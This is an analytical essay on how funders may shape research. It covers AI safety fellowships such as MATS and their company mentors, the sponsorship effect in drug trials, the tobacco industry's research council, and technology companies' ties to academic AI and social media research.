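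MATS doesn't separate alumni who work for developers from those who work elsewhere. In one call for applicants, MATS counted "200+" alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, METR and other places. That total combines jobs at developers with jobs at the government body that tests their models, which are very different for this purpose. Constellation also lists companies and independent organisations together. An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey has a column for "frontier lab", with shares between 50% and 100% depending on the cohort, but it doesn't define the term and some cohorts had only four or six respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

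In 2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes, or 46% of the total, answered a survey. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be about 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing so, and about 90% if all of them were. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey data aren't enough to narrow it.

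Even perfect figures would need a comparison group, because young AI researchers often go to industry without a fellowship. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. Few fellows resemble either group. Still, some of the people Anthropic hired through its fellowship would have joined a developer anyway, and one MATS fellow said that without the programme they would probably have looked for a research engineering job at an AI lab.

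### Why selection and steering are hardest to separate here

Most fellows have no earlier papers for an investigator to compare with their later ones, and the programmes welcome applicants who haven't published. A fellow's first safety paper is often the one they write with their mentor.

Selection and steering also happen within a few months of each other. Applicants who distrust a company may not apply, the company looks for people interested in its mission, and mentors pick applicants whose thinking they like and then teach them. If a fellow leaves with her mentor's opinions, any of these steps could explain it.

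When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort at the start what they would have done without the programme, 24% expected they would have done alignment research alone, 13% would have done it with another mentor, and 21% would have worked at a technology company on something else. The programme therefore seems to have brought a good number of people into the field, or at least kept them in it for the winter. These answers are guesses by people who had just won a place, and they don't show whether the programme changed fellows' opinions.

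MATS may already have the best evidence. Applicants describe their motivation and rank mentors before the program starts, and the mentors' rankings show who narrowly missed a place. MATS could follow the applicants who got a place and those who narrowly missed one for several years. If 40% of fellows with company mentors later joined a developer, compared with 25% of similar applicants who had also wanted a company mentor but went to an independent one, MATS would have to follow roughly 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It now runs three cohorts a year, so it could reach that number in a few years, though only some applicants in each cohort would be similar enough to compare.

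This comparison would separate the effect of the company mentor from the effect of the fellowship, which the usual alumni survey can't do. It would work less well for studying opinions, because MATS would have to ask applicants for theirs, and applicants have a reason to give the answers they think a mentor would like.

### Are company mentors worth the risk?

The strongest reason to use company staff as mentors is that there are few alternatives. The people MATS interviewed said that safety organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise juniors, even where they had money to hire. In the 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. A developer that lends its staff to a fellowship therefore provides supervision that a philanthropist cannot easily buy.

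Fellows do not always go on to work at the companies whose staff mentored them. Marius Hobbhahn's MATS mentor was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Hobbhahn went on to run Apollo Research, one of the groups now assessing OpenAI from the inside, and says the organisation "almost certainly" would not exist without MATS. Joseph Bloom learned from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS claims that around 10% of its alumni have helped to found AI safety start-ups. If fellowships had excluded company mentors, the field would probably have fewer independent evaluators.

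Fellows who join AI developers may bring outside ideas with them, and some safety work can only be done where the largest models are. Newcomers can also learn engineering there that few universities could teach. Some fellows would otherwise have taken ordinary software jobs, so the fellowship gave the field researchers it would not have had.

However, the same few people have trained a large part of a small field. Nina Panickssery was Hubinger's fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored MATS fellows. Former MATS staff have relaunched the Astra fellowship and manage Anthropic's partnerships with outside safety groups, according to Kidd. OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation, whose alumni have gone to both METR and OpenAI. An evaluator and the company it evaluates may therefore have learned from the same people what counts as a dangerous result. If both wrongly assumed that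 a short test before release would reveal a dangerous ability, neither would be likely to notice the mistake, even if the evaluator took no money from the company.

The worry about shared training is easy to overstate. Doctors who trained in the same hospitals still find one another's mistakes, and METR and Apollo have both published findings that were unwelcome to developers. Shared training also helps evaluators understand what a company is doing. The worry applies most to questions that nobody in the group thinks to ask, and critical findings on familiar topics can't show that there are no such questions.

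Fears about a future employer are easier to deal with. MATS's interviewees suggested that every fellow should leave with a standard assessment of her skills from her mentor. If the mentor had to complete it before seeing the final draft of the paper, a fellow could add a paragraph at the end that was awkward for the company without risking her reference. Programmes could also give each fellow a second adviser from outside the company, but that would take time from independent researchers, who are already in short supply.

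## What tobacco and drug research showed about sponsors and results

Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of a large number of AI safety studies by who paid for them. Medical researchers have done this for drug trials since the mid-1990s. Lawsuits have also revealed what tobacco companies privately wanted from the research they funded.

### How to measure a funding effect

A funding effect is a statistical association, across a group of studies, between who paid for each study and what it concluded. Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University, said in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the tendency appears "on a population scale", so any single company-funded trial may be accurate.

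According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers usually study the effects of sponsorship by collecting trials of a class of drugs, grouping them by declared funder and comparing the outcomes. Drug trials suit this method because most have declared funders and many use similar methods to address the same question.

Suppose 75 of 100 company-funded trials favour a new drug, compared with 60 of 100 publicly funded trials. The risk ratio is 75% divided by 60%, or 1.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a favourable result are 75 to 25 (3) in the company trials and 60 to 40 (1.5) in the others, so the odds ratio is 2. The same trials can seem to show a small or a large effect, depending on which statistic is used.

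### What the reviews found

The largest review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Bero and three colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each comparing drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers included more than 8,000 trials.

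| Feature of the study | Papers | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

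If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 company studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that company studies could have been much more or much less favourable than independent ones.

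The team also looked for the usual signs of a badly run study. Company studies were no worse than others at assigning patients to treatments at random, hiding the assignments in advance, following patients up or reporting all the outcomes. They were better at keeping people from knowing who was getting which treatment (blinding). A reader using the standard checklist would therefore have trusted the company studies at least as much as the others. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the checklist misses an industry bias.

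An earlier review, *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003), pooled eight articles covering 1,140 studies and calculated an odds ratio of 3.60 (confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91) for conclusions that favoured industry. The difference between this figure and Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.34 may come mostly from the choice of statistic. If 65% of independent studies favoured the product, an odds ratio of 3.60 would mean that 87% of company studies did, and the risk ratio would be 1.34. The two reviews probably share some trials, so they are not fully independent. The 2003 review also reported that about a quarter of biomedical investigators had ties to industry.

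Cochrane's search for papers stopped in 2015, but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still relies on its estimate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that trial reports describe exactly what the funder did. Newer studies are mostly consistent with Cochrane's estimate. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those funded partly by industry. The comparison doesn't include trials without industry money, so it can't show the full size of the effect.

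Two recent studies found little or no effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) examined 178 trials in hand surgery and found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023), a study of heart trials, found that industry funding made almost no difference to the size of the treatment effect. However, industry had funded 88% of those trials, and the paper acknowledges that it might have missed a difference because there were so few others to compare. The average across medicine may hide fields where the effect is small or absent.

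### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

A company can affect a trial's outcome by choosing what to compare its drug with. In CAUT Bulletin's *Conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (2003), Bekelman said that company trials were far more likely than others to compare a new drug with a placebo instead of an existing medicine. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the one doctors already prescribe, so even a flawless trial can make a drug look better than it is. Some placebo trials have an innocent explanation, since the FDA recommends them for new antidepressants, alongside trials against the current standard treatment.

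A funding effect could also arise because companies fund drugs that work. That would be good judgement rather than bias, and the reviews can't rule it out. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies funded psychiatric drugs that were more effective than those funded by governments and universities, and tested them against weaker competitors. To remove both causes, she compared trials of the same pair of drugs that had different sponsors.

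One of her pairs was Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, and Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Another pair was paroxetine and a placebo. In trials involving paroxetine's maker, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% improved on the drug and 23% on the placebo, an advantage of two points. The difference between the two advantages, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for that pair.

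Oostrom applied the same reasoning to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She found that a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the others in the trial, when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. Sponsored trials tend to come earlier in a drug's life, when its results may be unusually good by chance. The estimate fell by 15% when she used only trials published after the drug was approved.

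#### Dose and outcome

A company can also choose the dose of a rival drug. Too low a dose makes the drug look weak, and too high a dose causes more side effects. Doses did not explain Oostrom's result. They were similar whoever paid for the trial, and the effect was about as large when she compared only trials that used the same dose. The features of trial design and patients she could observe together accounted for about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error ran from −38% to 45%. She could not observe some other features, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

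Even for a single trial, it can be hard to settle whether the design is fair. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, paid for a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort, and its 2001 report concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. The report criticised earlier, favourable research for comparing the herb with inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics replied that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not claim it worked for such patients.

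The evidence on outcome measures is mixed. A company may measure several outcomes and report only the best, or choose one that responds quickly, as the makers of heart drugs did when they backed researchers who counted arrhythmias. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* (2016) reported that researchers with conflicts of interest were more likely to report only some of their outcomes. But Cochrane found no difference in selective reporting between company studies and others. Oostrom used the same standard measures for every trial, so the choice of outcomes can explain little of her result.

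#### Publication

The strongest direct evidence in Oostrom's study is for selective publication. She had results from 77 unpublished trials as well as the published ones. Results for a sponsored drug were more likely to be published if the drug had done well, and this relationship was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor.

She then estimated how much of the sponsorship effect came from missing trials. She had results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010, so there were roughly four trials for every one she could see. To make up for the missing trials, she counted each unpublished trial in her sample more than once. Counting each one four times cut the sponsorship effect by about half. Assuming four trials for every one in her whole sample cut it by about 90%, but this meant counting each unpublished trial 19 times, so the second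 figure is reliable only if those trials were typical of all the missing ones.

A policy change gives some further support. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients, which made it harder to hide disappointing trials. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that date. Other rules and practices changed in the same years, including an American law on reporting results, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

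Contracts can make it easier for a company to withhold a trial, as the Danish protocols showed. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024) examined a sample of 82 industry-sponsored antibody trials. When the funder held the rights to data and publication, 81% of trials favoured the drug, compared with 63% when it did not. The sample is small enough that this gap could be due to chance.

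#### The wording of conclusions

Authors can also report accurate numbers and then recommend the drug more warmly than the numbers justify. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen et al., 2003) tested this by comparing trials while adjusting for how well each drug had worked. The odds that authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high in trials with for-profit funding as in trials with non-profit funding. The confidence interval was wide (2.0 to 14.4), so the size of the association is very uncertain, but differences in benefits or side effects did not seem to explain it.

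This fits Cochrane's finding that conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in company studies as in independent ones. If conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 company studies. People who read only a paper's conclusions would be misled most.

### The tobacco industry's research council

By 1953 several medical studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The historian Allan Brandt recounts in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that the American tobacco companies hired Hill & Knowlton, an already influential public relations firm. Its head, John Hill, advised them to become major sponsors of medical research. According to PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, sponsorship implied that the existing studies were inadequate and made the companies look willing to take part in science.

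In January 1954, tobacco companies published the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the United States. They promised to "cooperate closely with those whose task it is to safeguard the public health", to pay for research, and to appoint an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the industry.

The body they created, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan, who already believed cancer was largely hereditary. His associate director, Robert Hockett, had already directed research for the sugar industry, as the first scientific director of a foundation it set up in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

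The companies spent heavily on research, and some of it was good. But according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, the committee looked for other explanations of cancer instead of studying smoking. The council also paid for basic cancer biology. A study of how tumours grow in mice could advance medicine without revealing anything about cigarettes. Yet the companies cited their support for such work as proof that they took the question of smoking and cancer seriously. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), Brandt argues that the campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between the industry and universities.

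Company lawyers could approve some of the council's research, known as "special projects", without review by the scientific board. According to the findings that the Department of Justice (2003) proposed to a court during its lawsuit against the companies, reports on these projects went to the Committee of Counsel, a group of the companies' senior lawyers. The proposed findings covered the projects under the same heading as the preparation of witnesses. The Center for Indoor Air Research later made a similar distinction between projects that scientists reviewed and projects that executives chose.

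The government's findings were one side's case, but the judge, Gladys Kessler, accepted most of it. In her 2006 opinion in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, she also grouped the special projects with witness development as joint research directed by executives and lawyers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she found "overwhelming evidence" for most of the allegations, including that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. But she ruled that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

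Outsiders knew about the council's grants and distinguished scientists long before they learned its purpose. Lawsuits in the United States made the companies' internal papers public, and an archive at the University of California, San Francisco now holds them, as *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* explains. Researchers published the first study based on such documents in 1995, 41 years after the Frank Statement, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). The companies agreed to dissolve the council in a 1998 legal settlement, and Kessler's ruling barred them from recreating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

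Counting favourable and unfavourable conclusions would have missed much of what the council did, because a study of tumours in mice, for example, has no conclusion about cigarettes to count. The funding effect appears in tobacco research where companies paid for answers to the disputed question. *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019) reports that early research on second-hand smoke by people with industry ties overwhelmingly found it harmless.

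### Did the money change the researchers?

Oostrom's comparison is strong evidence that sponsorship itself causes part of the funding effect, since the choice of drug and rival can't explain her result. But if she is right about publication, most of the effect of sponsorship arises after the trial, when a company or its researchers leave a disappointing result unpublished. This could happen even if the researchers weren't picked for favouring the drug, didn't change their topics or opinions, and ran every trial as they would have for another sponsor.

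Steering is more likely in the wording of conclusions, though Als-Nielsen and colleagues' result has at least three explanations. Investigators may have written more favorable conclusions because of who was paying. The companies may have selected investigators who already liked the drug. Or company staff may have drafted the paper, as half of the American medical schools in the 2005 survey would have allowed. The reviews compare trials rather than investigators, so they can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare how investigators who had run both company-funded and publicly funded trials described similar results. If the same person described the company's drug more favorably, selection could not be the reason, and early drafts might show whether the favorable wording came from the investigator or the company.

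The tobacco documents are better evidence of what the donors intended than of how the scientists responded. Little's appointment looks like selection, because his view of cancer suited the industry before it hired him. Without the council's money, a biologist who used it to study tumours might have done the same work on a government grant, or she might have studied smoking instead. The companies' files could show what their lawyers hoped to get from her, but they would seldom show which she would have done.

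Industry-funded studies sometimes report less favourable results than independent ones. Macleod's *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?* (2014) discusses a finding by Bero and colleagues that industry-funded laboratory and animal studies reported smaller effects. Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review and the study of the Center for Indoor Air Research, so she did not find the same bias in every case. One plausible reason is that a company uses early studies to decide whether to go ahead with a drug, and an exaggerated result could lead it to waste money on human trials, which cost an average of $35 million each at the late stage. Once it has paid for those trials, it needs to persuade regulators and doctors, so a favourable result is worth much more to it.

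## Studies of technology companies' money in academic research

Technology studies are harder to compare than drug trials because they rarely have declared funders and shared questions. Scholars concerned about technology companies have therefore mostly counted how many professors or papers have links to a company. They have seldom tested whether those links change researchers' conclusions.

### Four computer science departments

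The best-known count of this funding is Abdalla and Abdalla's Grey Hoodie Project of 2021. They based the name on Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. They listed the tenured and tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

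Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52%) had received money from at least one of the technology companies studied. Among the 33 of these who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, 19 (58%) had received company money.

Companies were more likely to have funded professors who worked on AI, and writing about ethics made no further difference. Of the 83 professors who worked on AI, 48 (58%) had company money, the same share as among those who had written about ethics. Outside AI the figure was 29 of 66 (44%). The rise from 52% to 58% therefore doesn't show that companies take a special interest in people who might criticise them. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they suspected that work on AI explained the rise, though their text still emphasises the higher figure for ethics.

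They also had no information on a large share of the professors.

| Professors | Funded by Big Tech | Not funded | Unknown | Share of those known | Share if no unknowns, or all of them, had company money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

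The true share could be below 52% if the professors with unknown funding are less likely to have received company money. A professor who has won an award from Google has a good reason to put it on her website, while one with no awards may not bother to post a CV. But the true share could also be higher, because Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors as unfunded if their CVs listed no company grants, and some may have left grants out.

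Funding of any size and date counted, so a professor who won one small award 15 years ago counted the same as one whose laboratory would close without Google. A wider measure added graduate fellowships and any past work for the companies, including internships and consulting. On that measure, 125 of 148 professors (84%) had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 who had written about ethics. This makes the wider measure little use for detecting influence, because it leaves only one professor who had written about ethics to compare with the other 32. The wider figures for AI professors also seem to contain a copying error. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley are identical to those for ethics, so the figures for the four universities don't add up to the published total of 75.

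Mohamed Abdalla criticised the technology industry despite having ties to it. He disclosed that he had once been an intern at Google and that some of his funding came from the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

In a smaller count, Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 commentary pieces about AI and society in the journals Nature and Science, 10 of which had at least one author who had taken money from one of the companies at some time. In another, they looked at workshops on ethics and fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a Big Tech company. The remaining workshop featured four heads of AI at large banks.

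None of this measures what the researchers found or argued. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that professors who need grants will feel pressure to adapt their work to the companies' views. Such steering is plausible, but their data show only who had received money. They could have looked for it by comparing the writing of the 19 funded ethics researchers with that of the 14 unfunded ones. They also said they could not prove that any company was trying to influence academics. By 2021, lawsuits had opened tobacco companies' files but not yet those of technology companies.

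*Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a student report for a research ethics course, repeated the 58% figure without mentioning that the funding of 16 of the 49 ethics researchers was unknown. Its full title refers to one university faculty, apparently in Norway, but the students collected no data there, so the report adds no evidence. It also cites Abdalla and Abdalla for the claim that universities would keep quiet about ethical issues raised by the companies that fund them. Abdalla and Abdalla said only that the Vector Institute had been largely quiet, and that its funders were not necessarily the reason.

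The count of commentary pieces seems to have changed in a similar way. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that an earlier study found that 59% of papers on ethical and societal implications "in top AI journals" had an author with financial ties to Big Tech. That figure almost certainly refers to the 10 of 17 pieces, but those came from two general science journals.

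### Social media research

The most detailed study of researchers' ties to technology companies has been in social media research. In 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues published a paper on how technology companies influence science. They argue mostly from earlier cases, but also give one rough count. Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received its funding or fellowships, while OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers, showed only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged money from Meta or Facebook. If each recipient had written two papers with the money, fewer than a quarter of those papers would have acknowledged it.

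The real gap could be much smaller, because an index of this kind can miss acknowledgements and some recipients may have published nothing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not accuse anyone of hiding money. They found several papers whose authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests, which suggests that the authors didn't think the funding mattered.

A more careful study followed in January 2026. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, one of the researchers, summarised it in a blog post, *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*. According to O'Connor (2026), at least half of high-profile social media research had disclosable ties to technology companies, and authors had often failed to disclose them. A tie is disclosable if it involves funding, collaboration or employment recent enough that a journal's rules ask authors to declare it.

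The study covered 295 papers in leading journals. The team used public data to look for ties between authors and companies and checked each one by hand. They found ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any, so roughly three in five papers with ties did not mention them. The true number of ties is probably higher, because public data rarely reveal unrestricted gifts, shares, consulting or collaborations that led to no paper.

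#### Why a past co-author counts

Having written a paper with a Meta employee a few years ago can be a conflict of interest even if no money changed hands. Social media companies decide which outsiders can use their data, and a colleague inside the company can be the way to get it. A study of millions of users can establish a young researcher's reputation. If she hopes to do another, she has much the same reason to stay on good terms with the company as a grantee who hopes for renewal. Journals commonly bar researchers from reviewing work by recent co-authors because a working relationship can affect judgement.

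Co-authorship is a weaker tie than a salary. The 49% includes both, so leaving out past co-authorship would give a lower figure.

#### From half of papers to four in five

The 10% of authors with the most company support had 79% of it, and the team described a small group with long-lasting relationships with the companies. A minority of authors with company ties can appear on half of all papers because most papers have several authors. If every paper had five authors and each had an independent 13% chance of a company tie, about half of the papers would have at least one author with a tie.

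Ties were also common among the people who judged the papers. About a third of the papers edited by working academics, rather than professional editors, had an editor with ties to industry. The team estimated that about 80% of papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with such ties.

The last step is less certain than the others because journals often keep reviewers' names secret. But a simple calculation shows how the figure could get so high. If three people review each paper and each has a 27% chance of a tie, the chance that none of them has one is 0.73³, or 39%. Since only 51% of papers have authors without ties, about 20% would have no ties among authors or reviewers, even if no editor had any.

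The 80% is easy to misread because it rises with the number of people involved in a paper, whether or not any of them does what a company wants. A paper that Meta paid for counts the same as one whose third reviewer once wrote an article with a Google engineer. The figure shows how hard it would be for a journal to find people with no ties to industry, not that companies influenced four in five papers.

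#### Topics

The team also grouped the papers by subject. Ties were common in research on how users share misinformation and uncommon in research on platform dynamics, meaning how platforms work and affect public life. The second kind of research is more likely to reveal harm caused by a company's design choices.

Other scientists seemed interested in platform research, since papers on platform dynamics received about twice as many academic citations each as papers on sharing misinformation. But there were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, so both subjects received a similar number of citations overall, and the misinformation papers got more public attention in total. Company support may therefore have made misinformation sharing more prominent by increasing the number of papers on it, much as it did for methods in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

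Companies also withhold much of the data needed to study platform dynamics, so some of the difference might exist even if they funded nobody. The team acknowledged that it could not tell whether ties had shifted scientists' priorities or companies had supported scientists whose priorities already suited them. It also could not tell whether ties helped scientists become prominent or companies sought out prominent scientists. It did not test whether researchers with ties reached more favourable conclusions than others on the same subject.

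Comparing the most connected authors' papers before and after their first tie could help answer the first question. The group is small enough to study person by person. Outsiders can't do this with the team's data because the team withheld records that would identify individual scientists. This protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also makes the 49% hard for others to check.

The team disclosed that Google or Meta had paid for two members' accommodation at conferences, and that one member had been named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. It seems difficult to work in this field for long without some contact with technology companies.

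### The replies, and Meta's files

Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to either paper in a journal. The best account of the objections comes from O'Connor, who is not neutral about them. She reports that academics with company funding or collaborators asked the team to tone down its work and accused it of being polemical. Some objected that technology is not as harmful as tobacco. Others said their friends at Meta were good people and good researchers.

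None of these complaints, as she reports them, disputes the counts. The point about good people is also a weak reply to the team's argument, because selection can skew a field even when its researchers are honest.

In October 2026, a lawsuit over harm to children made some of Meta's files public. O'Connor writes that Meta had included its lawyers in risky correspondence so it could claim legal privilege, and that the judge rejected the claim. By her account, the documents show that Meta's lawyers stopped its researchers from studying young people's mental health. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study limited to questions about "social support/positive outcomes". Meta also hoped to work with the US National Academies of Sciences on an assessment of social media and young people, and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions" it explored. If that failed, it planned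 to work with another group and make sure the assessment left out Meta's product features.

Abdalla and Abdalla said they lacked this kind of evidence about intent. It also fits the pattern in the 295 papers, where companies had few ties to research on the platforms themselves. However, O'Connor is summarising documents that support her own research, and her summary includes no response from Meta. The plans do not show that the National Academies or anyone else did what Meta wanted. They also concern one company's social media products, so they are not direct evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic chooses its safety grantees.

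#### Biased designs

In a second post, *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, O'Connor (2026) argued that the documents also contained explicit plans to bias the design of studies. Design bias arises when researchers choose a hypothesis, measure or time period that makes the result they want more likely, which they can do without falsifying data.

In one example that Bak-Coleman and colleagues gave in 2025, researchers at Twitter, now X, tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misleading posts. They found that people shared a post meaningfully less after a note appeared on it. But most sharing happens early, before there is a note, so the effect on total sharing would have been much smaller. Later research confirmed that delays made the notes much less effective.

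Standards of proof have also differed between studies. In a study of Meta's benefits for well-being, the company's researchers counted results with a p-value below 0.1 as statistically significant. The study of the 2020 American election used a stricter test. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.076, which did not count as significant but would have in the well-being study.

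This example is weaker than the one about notes. Researchers who test many outcomes should correct for the number of tests, because some results will look significant by chance. The lead academic authors also had the final say over the election project's analysis plan, so the stricter rule was not Meta's choice alone. The inconsistency is real, but it may reflect different teams' habits.

A donor can also limit a study openly, through the data it provides. Bak-Coleman and colleagues described a project in which Meta would give four laboratories data on teenage users through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The laboratories could not request the content that the teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own research had found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.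 Privacy is a good reason to withhold the posts, but Meta had evidently found a way to sort them into categories and could have shared only the categories.

#### Researchers whom nobody paid

According to O'Connor, the released documents also describe plans to discredit Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who warns that social media harms young people. Two days after O'Connor's first post, Candice Odgers, who has studied young people's mental health for 25 years, responded to a different accusation in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026). She objected to an article in The Times of London that she read as suggesting Meta had paid her and others to criticise Haidt's book. She wrote that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says, and that her views come from the data.

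When scientists' ties to companies are common and often undisclosed, readers may suspect any scientist whose conclusions suit a company. Odgers's agreement with Meta on this point could easily come from her reading of the evidence. Reliable disclosure would protect researchers like her, because readers could then trust a statement that an author had no ties.

Companies have also used their critics' funding to discredit them. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017) claimed that Google had paid scholars millions of dollars to produce hundreds of papers supporting its policy interests. It also said that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, had cited a Google-funded author in written answers to Congress without mentioning the funding. Google pointed out in response that the campaign group behind the report took money from Oracle, which had an interest in hurting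 Google. Abdalla and Abdalla noted that by replying this way, Google accepted their own view that a funder's interests can affect research. Readers had good reason to know about both the Google and the Oracle funding, but neither shows whether the papers or the report were accurate.

### Company presence in AI research

Two larger studies cover AI itself. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) is about natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg downloaded the papers from the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body, and used patterns such as "Ltd" and "University" to sort the authors' employers.

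Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. About a quarter of all papers had both company authors and authors from outside industry, while only 1,574 had company authors alone. Company authors were most common at the most prestigious conferences. At EMNLP, one of the top two, 35% of papers had a company author, compared with 18% at workshops.

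Bosten and Kleinberg call every such paper a conflict of interest. By their definition, a conflict exists whenever an academic also holds a company post, whether or not it affects her judgement. Their count goes beyond this definition by including papers on which an academic with no company post worked with someone who had one. It misses academics who receive company grants but have no company co-authors.

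Gnewuch and Ruas looked for companies among the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Over the last five years of that period it averaged 10%, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of papers.

Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite newer work and one another. The team worried that this made company-funded research insular, but researchers who work on the same large models will tend to cite one another whoever pays them. Companies may also fund researchers who are already successful, and expensive computing may produce results that others need to cite, which could explain the higher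 citation rates.

The unfunded papers are a poor comparison group because a paper written entirely by Google employees on their normal salaries may acknowledge no funder and so count as unfunded. The database also didn't cover NeurIPS, so Gnewuch and Ruas used another conference instead. They regard their funding figures as a lower bound.

The studies give very different answers to the question of how much of the field has company ties, mainly because they count different things.

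| Study | What it looked at | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Computer science professors at four universities, where known | Any past grant or award from 14 companies | 52% |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | The same departments | The above, plus graduate funding or past work for a company | 84% |
| The 2026 social media study | 295 papers in leading journals | An author's recent funding, collaboration or employment | 49% |
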